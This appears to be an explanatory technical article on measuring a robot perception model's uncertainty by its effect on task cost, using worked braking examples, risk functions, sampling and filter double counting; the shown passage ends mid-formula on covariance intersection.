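# Measuring a learned perception model's uncertainty by its effect on robot performance

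## Learned perception inside a robot, and what a goal-oriented measure is

Many robots perceive their surroundings through a learned model, usually a neural network trained on labelled examples. The model turns camera images or other sensor data into an estimate of the world, such as where objects are, how fast they are moving, or whether anything is standing on a runway. The estimate is sometimes wrong, and there are many published methods for measuring how wrong it may be. Most express this uncertainty in the units of the estimate, such as metres, or as probabilities. A goal-oriented measure converts the same uncertainty into the units of the robot's task, such as expected damage, lost time or the chance of a collision. Besides the perception model, the conversion requires an account of what the robot will do with the estimate and how much that action will hurt performance if the estimate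 is wrong.

### From a camera frame to a command

Suppose a self-driving car's front camera records a frame with a cyclist in it. An object detector takes in the pixels and outputs a box around the cyclist, a position in metres relative to the car, and a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that a cyclist is there. A forecasting module takes the positions from the last few frames and outputs several paths the cyclist may follow, each with a probability. The planner compares candidate paths for the car against those forecasts and picks one. The controller turns the chosen path into steering and braking commands, and the car's movement changes what the camera records in the next frame. The forecasting module, planner and controller are all downstream of the perception model and don't use the image, so they can't use any information the detector left out.

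*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) assigns an output, an uncertainty measure and an error to each module in such a chain, and a cost to the command at the end. Modules pass their outputs and uncertainty measures down the chain, but not their errors, because computing an error requires the ground truth. One of the paper's two test systems uses cameras on a Boeing aircraft to watch the runway when the aircraft is about to land. A detector draws boxes around possible vehicles and gives each box a confidence score. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame and computes the probability that the tracked object exists. The system's final output is advice to a pilot, who decides whether to land.

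The perception model has to estimate the state, meaning the facts about the robot and its surroundings that determine what happens next. Which facts the state includes depends on the task. For a camera-based system that steers an aircraft clear of other traffic, *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) uses a state with five entries: whether another aircraft is present, its relative altitude, its relative vertical speed, the time until the two aircraft come too close horizontally, and the last manoeuvre the system commanded.

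### Error, uncertainty and calibration

Prediction error is the difference between a model's output and the truth, and it is available only afterwards or in a test. An uncertainty measure is a number or distribution that the model produces beforehand. It may not match the error, since a prediction with high uncertainty can be right and one with very low uncertainty can be badly wrong.

Some of the uncertainty comes from noise in the data. Repeated measurements of the same distance vary slightly even when nothing has moved, and taking more of them does not remove the variation. *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* (Senanayake, 2024) distinguishes this "aleatoric" uncertainty from "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. In its example of epistemic uncertainty, a Mars rover's camera cannot show whether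 the ground behind a boulder is flat or drops by two metres. A car trained only on data from Arizona similarly lacks knowledge when it encounters snow in Boston.

Noise is fairly easy to estimate, but lack of knowledge is harder because a single trained network gives an answer even in regions where it had no data. The common remedy is to use several models. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, and the spread of their answers is the uncertainty estimate. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network by switching off a random part of it on each of several passes over the same image. A network can also output a mean and a variance instead of a single value, or just a confidence score, as the runway detector does. Other models return a prediction set, such as every position within some region, which should contain the truth with a chosen probability.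 Conformal prediction is one way to build these sets, and it uses held-out data to determine their size.

Downstream modules often receive only a one-number summary of all this, typically a variance or an entropy. The entropy of a set of possible outcomes with probabilities p is −Σ p log p. As Senanayake observes, this formula uses only the outcomes' probabilities, not what the outcomes are. A detector split evenly between a child and a plastic bag therefore has the same entropy, one bit, as a detector split evenly between a van and a lorry. Variance depends on how far apart the possibilities are, but it counts a two-metre error towards the car the same as one away from it.

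Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a detector gives a thousand boxes a score of 0.8, about 800 of them should contain a real object. Deglurkar and colleagues note that uncertainty measures often need correcting before they are calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated detector can be useless for telling one box from another, if it gives every box the same score, equal to the overall share of real objects. Scores can also match the frequencies over a whole test set while being too high at night and too low by day.

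### The cost of acting on an estimate

Write s for the true state, o for the sensor data, and ŝ = f(o) for the perception model's estimate. A decision rule π, which stands for everything downstream, maps an estimate to an action. J(s, a) is the cost of taking action a when the true state is s. The robot picks its action from ŝ but bears the consequences in s, so the excess cost of an estimate is

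J(s, π(ŝ)) − J(s, π(s)),

the cost of acting on the estimate minus the cost of acting on the truth. Excess cost, like prediction error, requires the truth. Until the truth comes out, the perception model can supply at best a probability distribution over s, and a goal-oriented measure is a statistic of the cost or the excess cost under that distribution. It may be the mean, the probability that the cost passes some limit (a failure probability), or an average over the worst outcomes.

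Suppose a car is approaching a stationary van. Braking has a cost of 1, for the delay. Driving on has a cost of zero if the van is more than 40 metres away and 100 if it is nearer. The car brakes whenever the estimated distance is 40 metres or less. The model's distribution puts 90% probability on 45 metres and 10% on 35. Its estimate is 45 metres, so the car drives on. If the van is at 45 metres, the excess cost is zero. If it is at 35, driving on has a cost of 100, whereas a car that knew the true distance would have braked at a cost of 1, so the excess cost is 99. The mean excess cost is therefore 9.9, and the failure probability is 10%. If the van were 40 metres further away, with the same spread in the distribution, the variance and entropy would be unchanged, but the mean excess cost would be zero.

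If the van stays where it was but the rule changes so that the car brakes at any estimate of 50 metres or less, the car brakes and the cost is 1 at either distance. The mean excess cost falls from 9.9 to zero, although the perception model and its output are the same. A goal-oriented measure therefore depends on both the perception model and the decision rule, and a value calculated with one planner may not be useful with another.

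Deglurkar and colleagues go further and argue that an uncertainty measure has meaning only through what the downstream modules do with it. Their driving system forecasts the path of the nearest vehicle and plans around it, and its planner can be designed to treat the same uncertainty differently. One design penalises collisions more heavily when uncertainty is high, which keeps the car further from that vehicle. Another gives the forecast less weight and keeps to the middle of the lane. The baseline design ignores the uncertainty. When the planner uses the uncertainty measure, π takes it as an input alongside ŝ, and the definition of excess cost still applies. In one analysis, Deglurkar and colleagues start with the system's actual cost and subtract the cost it would have incurred with access to the other vehicle's true future. They call the result relative cost, which is the same as excess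 cost.

Excess cost can also be negative. Under the cautious 50-metre rule, if the van is 45 metres away but the estimate is 55, the car drives on at a cost of 0. Given the true distance, it would have braked needlessly at a cost of 1. The excess cost is therefore −1, because the error cancelled the rule's over-caution. This cannot happen when the rule is optimal for a known state, as the 40-metre rule is, because no action is then better than the one chosen using the true state. Few real planners are optimal, so an average excess cost near zero may mean that lucky errors are offsetting harmful ones.

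Whether to use the cost or the excess cost depends on the purpose. Corso and colleagues describe a motor-driven pendulum that has tipped too far for its motor to bring it back. It will fall whatever the perception model outputs, so the cost is high but the excess cost is zero. An engineer deciding where more training images would help needs the excess cost, and Corso and colleagues use a similar subtraction for this purpose. An operator deciding whether to halt the robot needs the cost itself. Neither quantity corrects for errors in the model's probabilities. If the real chance that the van is at 35 metres is 30% but the model puts it at 10%, the reported mean excess cost is 9.9, a third of the correct value of 29.7.

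### Costs that arrive later

In the van example, the cost was immediate. On a working robot, a bad estimate alters the next few actions, and harm follows seconds later unless a better frame corrects the mistake first. The usual framework for delayed costs is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a cost C(s, a) for each step, and a discount factor γ that gives later costs less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The aircraft system's state must therefore include vertical speed, because altitude alone would not determine where the other aircraft goes next.

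A robot that starts in state s₀ with action a₀ and follows π from then on runs up a total of

Z = C(s₀, a₀) + γ C(s₁, a₁) + γ² C(s₂, a₂) + …

Z is random because the transitions are random. The value function Q(s, a) is the expected value of Z for a given first state and action. High values are bad here, unlike in the reward convention common in reinforcement learning. Setting J equal to Q makes excess cost cover the whole future, which requires an assumption about how well the robot perceives after the present frame. If all later actions are based on the true states, the formula measures the effect of a single mistake. Corso and colleagues instead draw the later errors from an assumed error distribution, so further mistakes can follow the present one, as they would on a real robot.

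A mean can look harmless when a rare outcome is a disaster. Conditional value at risk, CVaR, averages only the bad tail. For a level α between 0 and 1, the value at risk VaR_α is the smallest cost x such that Z stays at or below x with probability at least α, and

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≥ VaR_α(Z)].

CVaR at α = 0.95 is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. It becomes the ordinary mean as α falls to 0 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 1. (Corso and colleagues describe the tail in one sentence as the worst α-fraction, but their formula averages the worst 1 − α.) For the car that keeps driving towards the van, the mean cost is 10 and the CVaR at 0.95 is 100. Corso and colleagues prefer CVaR to the mean as a precaution, because the finished perception model's errors will not match the assumed distribution exactly.

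### Where the idea came from

Computer vision had methods for propagating errors in the 1990s, well before neural networks dominated the field. Haralick's *Propagating Covariance in Computer Vision* showed how to compute the covariance matrix of a vision step's result from that of the input noise (its variances and correlations). The first-order rule, which holds only for small noise, is Σ_out = A Σ_in Aᵀ, where A holds the sensitivity of each output to each input. Liu, Kanungo and Haralick (2005), in *On the use of error propagation for statistical validation*, used predicted error statistics to check software that computes the 3D positions of building corners. In *Performance Characterization in Computer Vision*, Haralick outlined how to connect errors to their consequences. He wanted engineers to derive the performance of a whole algorithm from that of its parts, and he gave the last part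 an error criterion specific to the application. He also warned that algorithms which tolerate a little noise on every input often fail when a few inputs are grossly wrong. A detector that misses a pedestrian gives the planner this second kind of error, which a covariance matrix for the detected objects does not describe.

Numerical analysis has its own "goal-oriented" tradition. Engineers who compute the stress in a machine part get an approximate solution, and the classical estimate of its error is one global figure for the whole part. Prudhomme and Oden (1999), in *On goal-oriented error estimation for elliptic problems*, objected that such a figure tells an engineer little about the stress at the one critical point. They solved a second, "dual" problem for an influence function, which gives the weight of each source of error in the quantity of interest. Yoon, Qian and Dougherty (2013),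 in *Quantifying the Objective Cost of Uncertainty in Complex Dynamical Systems*, put operating cost into the definition of uncertainty itself, and applied it to interventions in gene networks. Their mean objective cost of uncertainty, as Yoon, Qian and Dougherty (2020), in *Quantifying the Multi-Objective Cost of Uncertainty*, restate it, is

η = E[ξ_θ(ψ*) − ξ_θ(ψ_θ)].

Here θ is the unknown true model, ξ_θ(ψ) is the cost of using controller ψ when θ is true, ψ_θ is the best controller for θ, and ψ* is the controller with the lowest expected cost over all the possible models. No controller has a lower cost than ψ_θ when θ is true, so η is never negative. In the van example, braking has the lowest expected cost, 1, while a driver who knew the distance would have an average cost of 0.1. So η is 0.9, which decision theorists would call the value of perfect information. The car with the 40-metre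 rule has an expected cost 9.9 higher than that driver's, and the 9 beyond η comes from treating its estimate as certain. Yoon and colleagues also tried the measure on a sum of two bowl-shaped cost functions of unknown steepness. When the lowest points of both bowls were in the same place, η stayed at zero however wide the range of possible steepness, while variance and entropy grew with the range. When they moved the bowls apart, η became positive for the same uncertainty and rose with the distance between them.

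## Why the same error costs more in one state or task than in another

A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m to stop. The controller applies the brakes when the perceived distance falls to 20 m, so with perfect perception the car stops 1.25 m short of the obstacle. If the perception model places the obstacle 3 m too far away, the car starts braking at a true distance of 17 m and hits the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s. If the model places it 3 m too near, the car starts braking at 23 m and stops 4.25 m short. When the obstacle is 60 m away, the same errors give estimates of 63 m and 57 m, both above the 20 m threshold, so neither changes the command. The squared error is 9 m² in all four cases, but only the overestimate near the braking threshold causes a crash.

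### Direction, thresholds and time

An overestimate of x metres causes a collision if x is more than 1.25, and the impact speed is √(12(x − 1.25)) m/s. The speed climbs steeply at first. An overestimate of 1.2 m does no damage, while one of 1.5 m gives an impact at 1.7 m/s. Underestimates never cause a collision in this example, only an early stop, so a model that tends to underestimate would be safer here than an unbiased model with the same spread. (With another vehicle close behind, braking early has a risk of its own.)

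In a single frame, the error matters only if the true distance and the estimate are on opposite sides of the 20 m threshold. A 3 m overestimate does this when the obstacle is between 17 and 20 m away, and a 3 m underestimate does it between 20 and 23 m. Outside those ranges, the car acts as it would have with the true distance, so the excess cost is zero. A controller that steers in proportion to its distance from the lane centre has no such threshold, so every error changes its output a little. A planner that must choose between passing on the left and passing on the right has a very sharp threshold, where a small error can reverse the choice.

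The crash speed of 4.6 m/s also depends on the error lasting for the whole approach. If the error lasts for one frame, its effect depends on how far the car travels before the next one. At ten frames a second, the car covers 1.5 m between frames. A single overestimate at 20 m delays braking until 18.5 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 1.7 m/s. At thirty frames a second, the delay is 0.5 m and the car stops in time. After a single bad frame at 60 m, there are more than two and a half seconds to get a better estimate before the car has to brake.

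An error can also come too late to matter. Suppose the car has reached 10 m without braking. It will crash whatever the next estimate is, so a further error has no excess cost if the cost depends only on whether there is a collision. If the cost is the impact speed, one more missed frame at ten frames a second raises it from 10.2 to 11.1 m/s. When the goal is to avoid the collision, accuracy matters most just before the last moment when the right command could still prevent it.

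An error's effect on performance depends on the task as well as the state. With the same error and the same brakes, stopping 4.25 m short is harmless on an open road, but it would be a failure for a driverless bus that has to line its doors up with a platform.

### Tolerance in manipulation

Robot arms make this kind of tolerance easy to measure, because an experimenter can repeat a task thousands of times and choose the error on each attempt. In *Object Pose Estimation in Robotics Revisited*, Hietanen, Latokartano and colleagues (2019) measured it with a real arm on four tasks, three of them from an engine manufacturer's production line. The errors were in the object's pose, meaning its position along three axes and its rotation about them. For each task, they first moved the gripper away from the correct grasp, one axis at a time, until the task always failed. They then had the robot attempt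 the task with about 3,300 random errors inside those limits. For any pose error, a weighted average over attempts with similar errors gives the probability that the robot will complete the task.

The limits differed widely between fitting a cap to an engine block and dropping a flat part into a container:

| Error in | Fitting a motor cap | Dropping a part into a container |
|---|---|---|
| position, x | ±9 mm | −6.5 to +8.5 mm |
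| position, y | ±1 mm | ±21 mm |
| position, z | −1 to +5 mm | −12 to +17 mm |
| rotation about x | ±6.3° | ±15° |
| rotation about y | ±0.5° | ±15° |
| rotation about z | ±0.5° | ±15° |

The motor cap task always fails with an error of 2 mm along y, while the container task can succeed with an error of 20 mm. Tolerance also depends on the direction of the error. The motor cap task tolerates nine times as much error along x as along y, and along z it tolerates 5 mm one way and 1 mm the other. Along x, the container task tolerates, if anything, slightly less error than the motor cap task. These differences can change which perception method is better. When Hietanen and colleagues compared published pose estimation methods on a third task, fitting a motor frame, one method had a larger average alignment error than another but a higher average probability of success (0.28 against 0.21).

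*Benchmarking Off-The-Shelf Solutions to Robotic Assembly Tasks* (2021) uses a similar procedure for pushing a peg into a hole. The experimenters shift the assumed position of the hole by known amounts and map the "tolerance area" within which insertion still succeeds. They use this area to estimate how difficult each peg and hole are to fit together.

Rotation error seems to matter much less when the robot only has to pick an object up. Burde, Burget and Sattler (2026), in *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping*, simulated about 18.9 million grasps of 21 objects with nine grippers. Each grasp worked when the pose was exact, but the simulated robot aimed it at an estimated pose while the object stayed in its true one. Small errors had little effect on success, which dropped sharply once the error passed a threshold. Three-dimensional position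 error predicted failure well, while rotation error predicted it poorly.

This is consistent with the half-degree limit for the motor cap, which has to line up with its screw holes. Burde and colleagues counted a grasp as successful if the gripper lifted the object without dropping it, whichever way the object was facing. Their result comes from simulation alone, which they name as its main limitation. *Is Image-based Object Pose Estimation Ready to Support Grasping?* (2025) defines success differently, requiring the object to end up within 5 cm of its intended distance from the base of the robot's hand. A stricter limit would turn some successes into failures without any change in perception.

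A planner can also respond to low tolerance by changing how the robot moves. In *Pushing Fast and Slow* (Agboh and Dogar, 2018), a robot must push an object across a surface without dropping it off the edge. The uncertainty is in the object's motion, not its perceived position, and the planner assumes that faster pushes increase it. On a wide table with a large target area, the planner chose one fast push, which took under two seconds on a real robot. It used 21 slow pushes on a narrow strip, where a standard controller that ignored the uncertainty pushed the object off. With the adaptive planner, low tolerance reduces performance largely by slowing the robot, so counting only dropped objects would leave out much of the effect.

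### An exact formula in the linear-quadratic case

One standard problem in control theory has an exact formula for the cost of an estimation error. In this problem, the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, s′ = As + Ba, and each step has a quadratic cost, sᵀWs + aᵀRa. The target state is zero, W sets the penalties for being away from it, and R sets those for control effort. Without discounting, the lowest possible total cost from state s is sᵀPs, where the matrix P depends only on A, B, W and R. The best action is a = −Ks, with K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

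Suppose the robot takes some action a, and acts optimally on exact estimates from then on. Its total cost is

Q(s, a) = sᵀWs + aᵀRa + (As + Ba)ᵀP(As + Ba).

As a function of a, this is a bowl with its lowest point at −Ks. The terms that are quadratic in a add up to aᵀ(R + BᵀPB)a, and they set the steepness of the bowl. An action that differs from the best one by d therefore costs dᵀ(R + BᵀPB)d more. Now let the estimate be ŝ = s + e. The controller outputs −K(s + e), which differs from the best action by −Ke, and the excess cost is

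eᵀKᵀ(R + BᵀPB)Ke = eᵀMe, where M = Kᵀ(R + BᵀPB)K.

The excess cost eᵀMe does not depend on the true state s. If the errors average zero and have covariance matrix Σ, the expected excess cost is the trace of MΣ (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is a weighted sum of the error variances and covariances. When there is an error at every step, the total excess cost is the sum of eᵀMe over the steps, with no cross terms between errors at different steps.

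Suppose a machine has two independent axes, and on each axis the next position is the present position plus the commanded move. Engineers call this system an integrator, and its A and B are both identity matrices. Let the state weights be 100 on the first axis and 1 on the second, as they might be for a cutting tool whose depth matters far more than its position along the groove. Rearranging the equation that defines P gives M = W + AᵀPA − P. Because A is the identity, the last two terms cancel and M equals W, whatever the weight on control effort. In the simplest case, that weight is zero, and the tool moves straight to the estimated target position and misses by the estimation error. The penalty is the state weight times the squared error for one step, after which the tool uses the next estimate to correct the miss.

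One perception model for this machine has error variances of 0.01 and 1 on the two axes, so its expected excess cost per step is 100 × 0.01 + 1 × 1 = 2.0. A second model has variances of 0.04 and 0.25, so its expected excess cost is 100 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.25 = 4.25. The second model has the lower total variance, 0.29 compared with 1.01, so an engineer who chose by total variance would pick the model with more than twice the expected excess cost. If the task changed so that the two axes swapped weights, the costs would be about 100 and 25, and the second model would be the right choice.

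The weights in M depend on the task, through W and R, and on which state variables the error affects. They do not depend on the state, and an error e always has the same cost as −e. For the braking car, the cost depends on both the state and the sign of the error, because the controller switches at a threshold and an obstacle is a hard constraint. An engineer can linearise a nonlinear system around each point of a planned path, which gives a different M at each point and restores some dependence on the state. This works for small errors, but it still assigns the same cost to equal overestimates and underestimates, and it can't represent a cost that jumps when the robot touches a wall. Outside the linear-quadratic case, errors also interact, since one missed frame may be harmless only if the next is correct.

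### The risk function

Corso and colleagues compute the cost of an error numerically for systems that have no such formula. They treat the perception error as the action in a Markov decision process. The controller π is fixed, so the state s and the error e together determine the estimate s + e and the command π(s + e). The next state then follows with probability

T(s′ | s, π(s + e)).

In this process, an error model, p(e | s), replaces the images and the perception model. It gives the probability of each error in each state. An engineer can fit it to an earlier detector's mistakes or write it down from experience. The error e takes the place of the action, even though nobody chooses it, so standard methods for evaluating actions also work for errors.

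Let Z(s, e) be the total discounted cost when the present error is e and all later errors come from p. The risk function is

ρ_α(s, e) = CVaR_α[Z(s, e)].

This is the future cost of making error e in state s, and α sets how heavily the calculation weights bad outcomes from later errors and events. CVaR requires the whole distribution of Z, so Corso and colleagues store a histogram of future costs for every combination of state and error. They start from the final step, where the cost depends directly on the state, and work backwards. The histogram for an earlier step is a mixture of the histograms for the states and errors that may come next, weighted by their probabilities. The completed histograms give ρ for any α with little extra computation.

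Their small example is the pendulum, which a controller has to keep within 45° of upright. A neural network estimates its angle and speed from two successive camera images. Suppose the true angle is 0.2 radians, about 11°, and the pendulum is momentarily still. An error of +0.2 gives an estimate of 0.4, and the controller still pushes the pendulum back towards upright. An error of −0.2 gives an estimate of zero, so the controller applies no torque and the pendulum falls. The risk function is higher for the negative error, although a squared-error loss would be the same for both.

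### Training a perception model with the risk function

Corso and colleagues use ρ in training in two ways. They add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

L_R(s, ŝ) = L(s, ŝ) + λρ_α(s, ŝ − s).

L is an ordinary loss such as squared error, and λ sets the weight of the risk term. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, so ρ affects training only through its slope with respect to the estimate. If a state is equally dangerous whatever the error, ρ is flat there and the risk term has no effect. Where ρ has a slope, the risk term shifts the errors that the network cannot eliminate towards the less harmful side.

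They also use ρ to decide which training images to generate. Each state gets the weight

w_α(s) = max_e ρ_α(s, e) − ρ_α(s, 0),

which is the risk of the worst error minus the risk of no error, and they sample states in proportion to it. For the pendulum, the weight is highest in a band of states where the right torque will save it and the wrong one will not. The maximum takes no account of how likely the worst error is, so a state can get a high weight because of an error that the network almost never makes.

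For the aircraft system described earlier, the only error in the risk function is a missed detection. A false alarm causes a needless manoeuvre but, in their model, does not raise the risk of collision. The detector gives each possible aircraft a score q between 0 and 1, and the system counts the aircraft as present if the score passes a threshold. A hard threshold has no useful slope for training, so Corso and colleagues replace it with the mixture

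q ρ_α(s, detected) + (1 − q) ρ_α(s, missed).

The slope of this expression is the difference between the two risks, so training pushes hardest for a confident detection in states where a miss would do the most harm. The weights follow the pattern of the braking example. They are highest when there is just enough time left to avoid the other aircraft, and low when a collision is too close for any manoeuvre to help.

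### Results on the pendulum and the aircraft

For the pendulum, Corso and colleagues measured the average number of steps before failure in 100 simulated runs of at most 500 steps, and trained each version five times. With 10,000 noisy training images and the ordinary loss, the average was 234 steps, with a standard error of 62. Adding the risk term raised it to 492, with a standard error of 6, at the best of five values of α, and to 391 at the worst. In a separate test, they used only 50 training examples. Drawing these uniformly gave an average of 152 steps, while drawing them by the risk weight gave the full 500 in all five trials at the best α. The other values of α gave between 273 and 438, with large standard errors, so the size of this second gain is much less certain.

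Performance seemed to fall when α was too large. Corso and colleagues suggest that the risk function had become too pessimistic. If it assumes that the worst errors will follow whatever the current estimate is, failure looks unavoidable from every state, and the accuracy of that estimate no longer affects the calculated risk.

The aircraft test used 1,000 simulated encounters with a second aircraft. Without avoiding action, each would have ended in a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally at the same time. Compared with a baseline detector, the risk-sensitive loss alone reduced near collisions slightly, risk-weighted training images reduced them by 33%, and the two together reduced them by 37%. The loss had made a large difference for the pendulum. Its effect was probably small here because a missed detection has no harmless direction, so training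 could only shift the detector's misses from some states to others.

The two detectors were nearly equal on conventional scores. Recall, the share of aircraft detected in a separate set of images, was 0.38 for the baseline and 0.39 with both techniques. Precision, the share of detections that were real aircraft, went from 0.78 to 0.79. The precision figure rules out the simplest explanation for the safety gain, which is that the new detector just raised more alarms.

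Some of the 33% may come from the risk-weighted training images being more similar to the test encounters, rather than from the risk weights. Those images used the same ranges of aircraft speed and relative heading as the test encounters, which were close to head-on. In the baseline's images, the other aircraft had a random position and orientation within the camera's view.

### Limits, and more recent methods

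The histograms need a finite grid of states. The pendulum has two state variables with 41 values each, or 1,681 combinations, and the calculation takes under a minute on one processor. Six variables at the same resolution would give nearly five billion combinations, and a street scene has far more than six variables. Corso and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with learned approximations, but they did not try this. Like other goal-oriented measures, the risk function must be recalculated for each new controller.

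A harder problem is the assumption that errors are Markov, meaning that each error depends only on the current state, not on earlier errors. Suppose a detector misses an aircraft in 60% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is about 0.6%. But if the detector misses the aircraft because it is pale against a pale sky, those conditions will probably last for all ten frames, making a long run of misses far more likely. An error model without memory would then understate the danger. The assumption also makes the method hard to apply to perception systems that filter their estimates over time, as the tracker in Deglurkar and colleagues' runway system does. Corso and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that their method gives no safety guarantee, so a system designed with it still needs separate validation.

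*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) pursues similar aims without this risk function. It compares three ways to train a robot that moves among pedestrians. In the first, the training signal from the navigation task passes back into the perception module, which can then become most accurate about the people who matter for the robot's path. In the second, the perception module keeps learning, but only from labelled data. The third freezes the module before navigation training starts. Joint training needs no grid of states and no fixed controller, since the controller and the perception module learn together. But it does not produce a function like ρ that an engineer could inspect to see which errors are dangerous.

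Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, correct a perception model's output while the car is driving, without changing the model. A second network turns the model's estimate into a set of states the car might really be in, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. Their "risk function" ranks states rather than errors. For the method to be safe, any command that keeps the car safe in a more dangerous state must also keep it safe in a less dangerous one. Braking for a car 17 m ahead satisfies this condition, because the same braking is safe if that car is really 20 m ahead. Steering is harder to fit to the condition, because a car near the left edge of its lane and a car near the right edge need opposite commands.

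Miao and colleagues tested the correction in 54 simulated driving scenarios that combined different roads, weather and controllers. With the exact state, the car finished all 54 safely. With the uncorrected perception model, it crashed or left its lane in 45, and the correction made 33 of those safe. Those 33 journeys took 2.8% longer on average than with the exact state. They prove that the car stays safe as long as the true state is always in the set. In a test on new data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. In the logs of the 12 scenarios that the correction did not make safe, the true state had fallen outside the set.

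## Passing a distribution of errors through the planner and controller

In the braking example, the car crashes if the perception model overestimates the distance by more than 1.25 m. Suppose the error has a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 m, and a single error lasts for the whole approach. The 1.25 m threshold is 0.42 standard deviations, so the chance of a collision is about 34%. At 10 m/s, the car needs 8.3 m to stop, so it crashes only if the overestimate is more than 11.7 m, or 3.9 standard deviations. With the same distribution of perception errors, the chance of a collision is then about 5 in 100,000.

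This calculation is easy because a single number, the error, determines whether the car crashes. A real planner is a large program with many inputs, and nobody can write down the full set of errors that lead to a crash. Engineers instead use approximations that turn a probability distribution over states into a distribution over costs, or into a statistic of that distribution, such as its mean.

### Planners with and without access to the uncertainty

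The car's controller receives only a point estimate, so the 34%, which is computed outside the system, does not affect when the car brakes. Before deployment, an analyst can choose a true state s, draw errors e from an error model and record the cost J(s, π(s + e)) for each one. On a running robot, the estimate ŝ and the command π(ŝ) are fixed, and the cost J(s, π(ŝ)) varies over the states s to which the perception model assigns some probability.

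A planner can instead take the distribution as an input and choose the action with the lowest expected cost. In the van example, it would brake, for an expected cost of 1 instead of 10. The braking car's controller could similarly use the distribution to limit the collision risk to 1%. A Gaussian error exceeds 2.33 standard deviations only 1% of the time, so the controller would brake when the estimated distance falls to 18.75 + 2.33σ metres, which is 25.7 m with σ = 3. To get this lower risk, the car stops 7 m short on average instead of 1.25 m.

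Some planners receive the uncertainty as a penalty. Toubeh and Tokekar (2019), in *Risk-Aware Planning by Confidence Estimation from Deep Learning-Based Perception*, planned routes for a ground robot using images taken from the air. A neural network labels each pixel of the image, and each label has a cost for driving over it: 1 for road, 5 for vegetation, 140 for a person. The cost of a pixel p is

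C(p) = L(p) + λV̂(p),

where L is the cost of the most likely label, V̂ is the spread of the label costs over several dropout passes or several networks, and λ is a weight. They report that the routes could be 18% less risky on average than with λ = 0. Since V̂ is in units of cost, doubt about whether a pixel shows a person counts for more than doubt about whether it shows a bush. But a spread is symmetric, so a pixel that may be safer than its label gets the same penalty as one that may be more dangerous. The engineer also has to choose λ by hand.

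### Sampling

Sampling, or Monte Carlo simulation, requires only a way to draw states and a way to run the planner. The analyst draws N states, finds the robot's action for each, and scores each outcome with J. The N costs approximate the whole cost distribution. Their average estimates the mean cost, the average of the worst 5% estimates the CVaR, and the failure probability is the fraction of costs above a limit c:

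p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1[J(sᵢ, aᵢ) > c],

where 1[…] equals one if the condition holds and zero if it doesn't.

This works for any planner, including one with sharp thresholds. The standard error of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/N), regardless of how many variables the state has. A thousand draws would estimate the 34% with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

Estimating the probability of a rare failure takes many draws. At 10 m/s, a thousand draws would almost certainly include no crash, and about two million are needed for a standard error of a tenth of the true probability. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing large errors more often than they occur and giving each a smaller weight to compensate, but it works well only if the analyst already knows roughly which errors are dangerous. A planner that samples while the robot is moving must also fit M × N evaluations into every planning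 cycle to compare M candidate actions on N states.

### Errors that last from frame to frame

On a moving robot, each draw has to be a whole sequence of errors, one for every frame. Suppose the braking car gets a new, independent error in every frame, with the same standard deviation of 3 m. At 30 frames a second, it travels 0.5 m between frames, and the last frame in which it can still brake in time is at 19 m. Assume that once it starts to brake, it continues until it stops. It then crashes only if every frame down to 19 m gives an estimate above 20 m. The probability of that is the product

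Φ((19 − 20)/3) × Φ((19.5 − 20)/3) × Φ((20 − 20)/3) × …,

where Φ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below the given value. The first three factors are 0.37, 0.43 and 0.50, and the whole product is about 0.6%.

Errors can also be partly persistent. The table compares four cases, all with a standard deviation of 3 m in each individual frame:

| How the error behaves over time | Chance of collision at 15 m/s |
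|---|---|
| One error for the whole approach | 34% |
| New error every frame, 10 frames a second | 26% |
| Half the variance persistent, half new every frame, 30 frames a second | 14% |
| New error every frame, 30 frames a second | 0.6% |

The risk falls because a single low reading is enough to start the brakes, and independent errors give the car many chances to get one. These errors also make the car brake early. At 30 frames a second, it starts to brake at 22.7 m on average and stops about 4 m short. In roughly one approach in seven, it starts to brake at 25 m or more.

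A test set of unrelated single images would show the same error variance in all four cases, so it could not distinguish a car that crashes in a third of its approaches from one that crashes in fewer than one in a hundred. An engineer needs recorded sequences to measure how long errors last. Long-lasting errors are likely in practice, as with the pale aircraft against a pale sky.

### Double counting in filters

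Most trackers reduce noise with a filter such as the Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from the earlier ones and weights the two by their variances. The standard version assumes that measurement errors are independent from frame to frame. If it averages n measurements with standard deviation σ, after correcting for the car's motion, it reports a variance of σ²/n. When any two errors have correlation r, the real variance of the average is

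σ²[r + (1 − r)/n].

With nine frames and σ = 3 m, the filter computes a standard deviation of 1 m. The true standard deviation is 2.2 m if half the variance is persistent (r = 0.5), and 3 m if the error is the same in every frame.

A planner that uses the filter's output will then leave too small a margin. Under the 1% rule, a reported standard deviation of 1 m puts the braking point at 21.1 m. If the real error is persistent with a standard deviation of 3 m, the car crashes in 22% of approaches. Here the planner uses the uncertainty correctly, but the standard deviation it receives is too small.

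Double counting also happens when two detectors process the same image and a filter combines their results as if they came from separate sensors, or when one filter's output goes into another as a fresh measurement. Covariance intersection is a standard remedy for combining two estimates with unknown correlation. It computes the combined covariance P from

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹,

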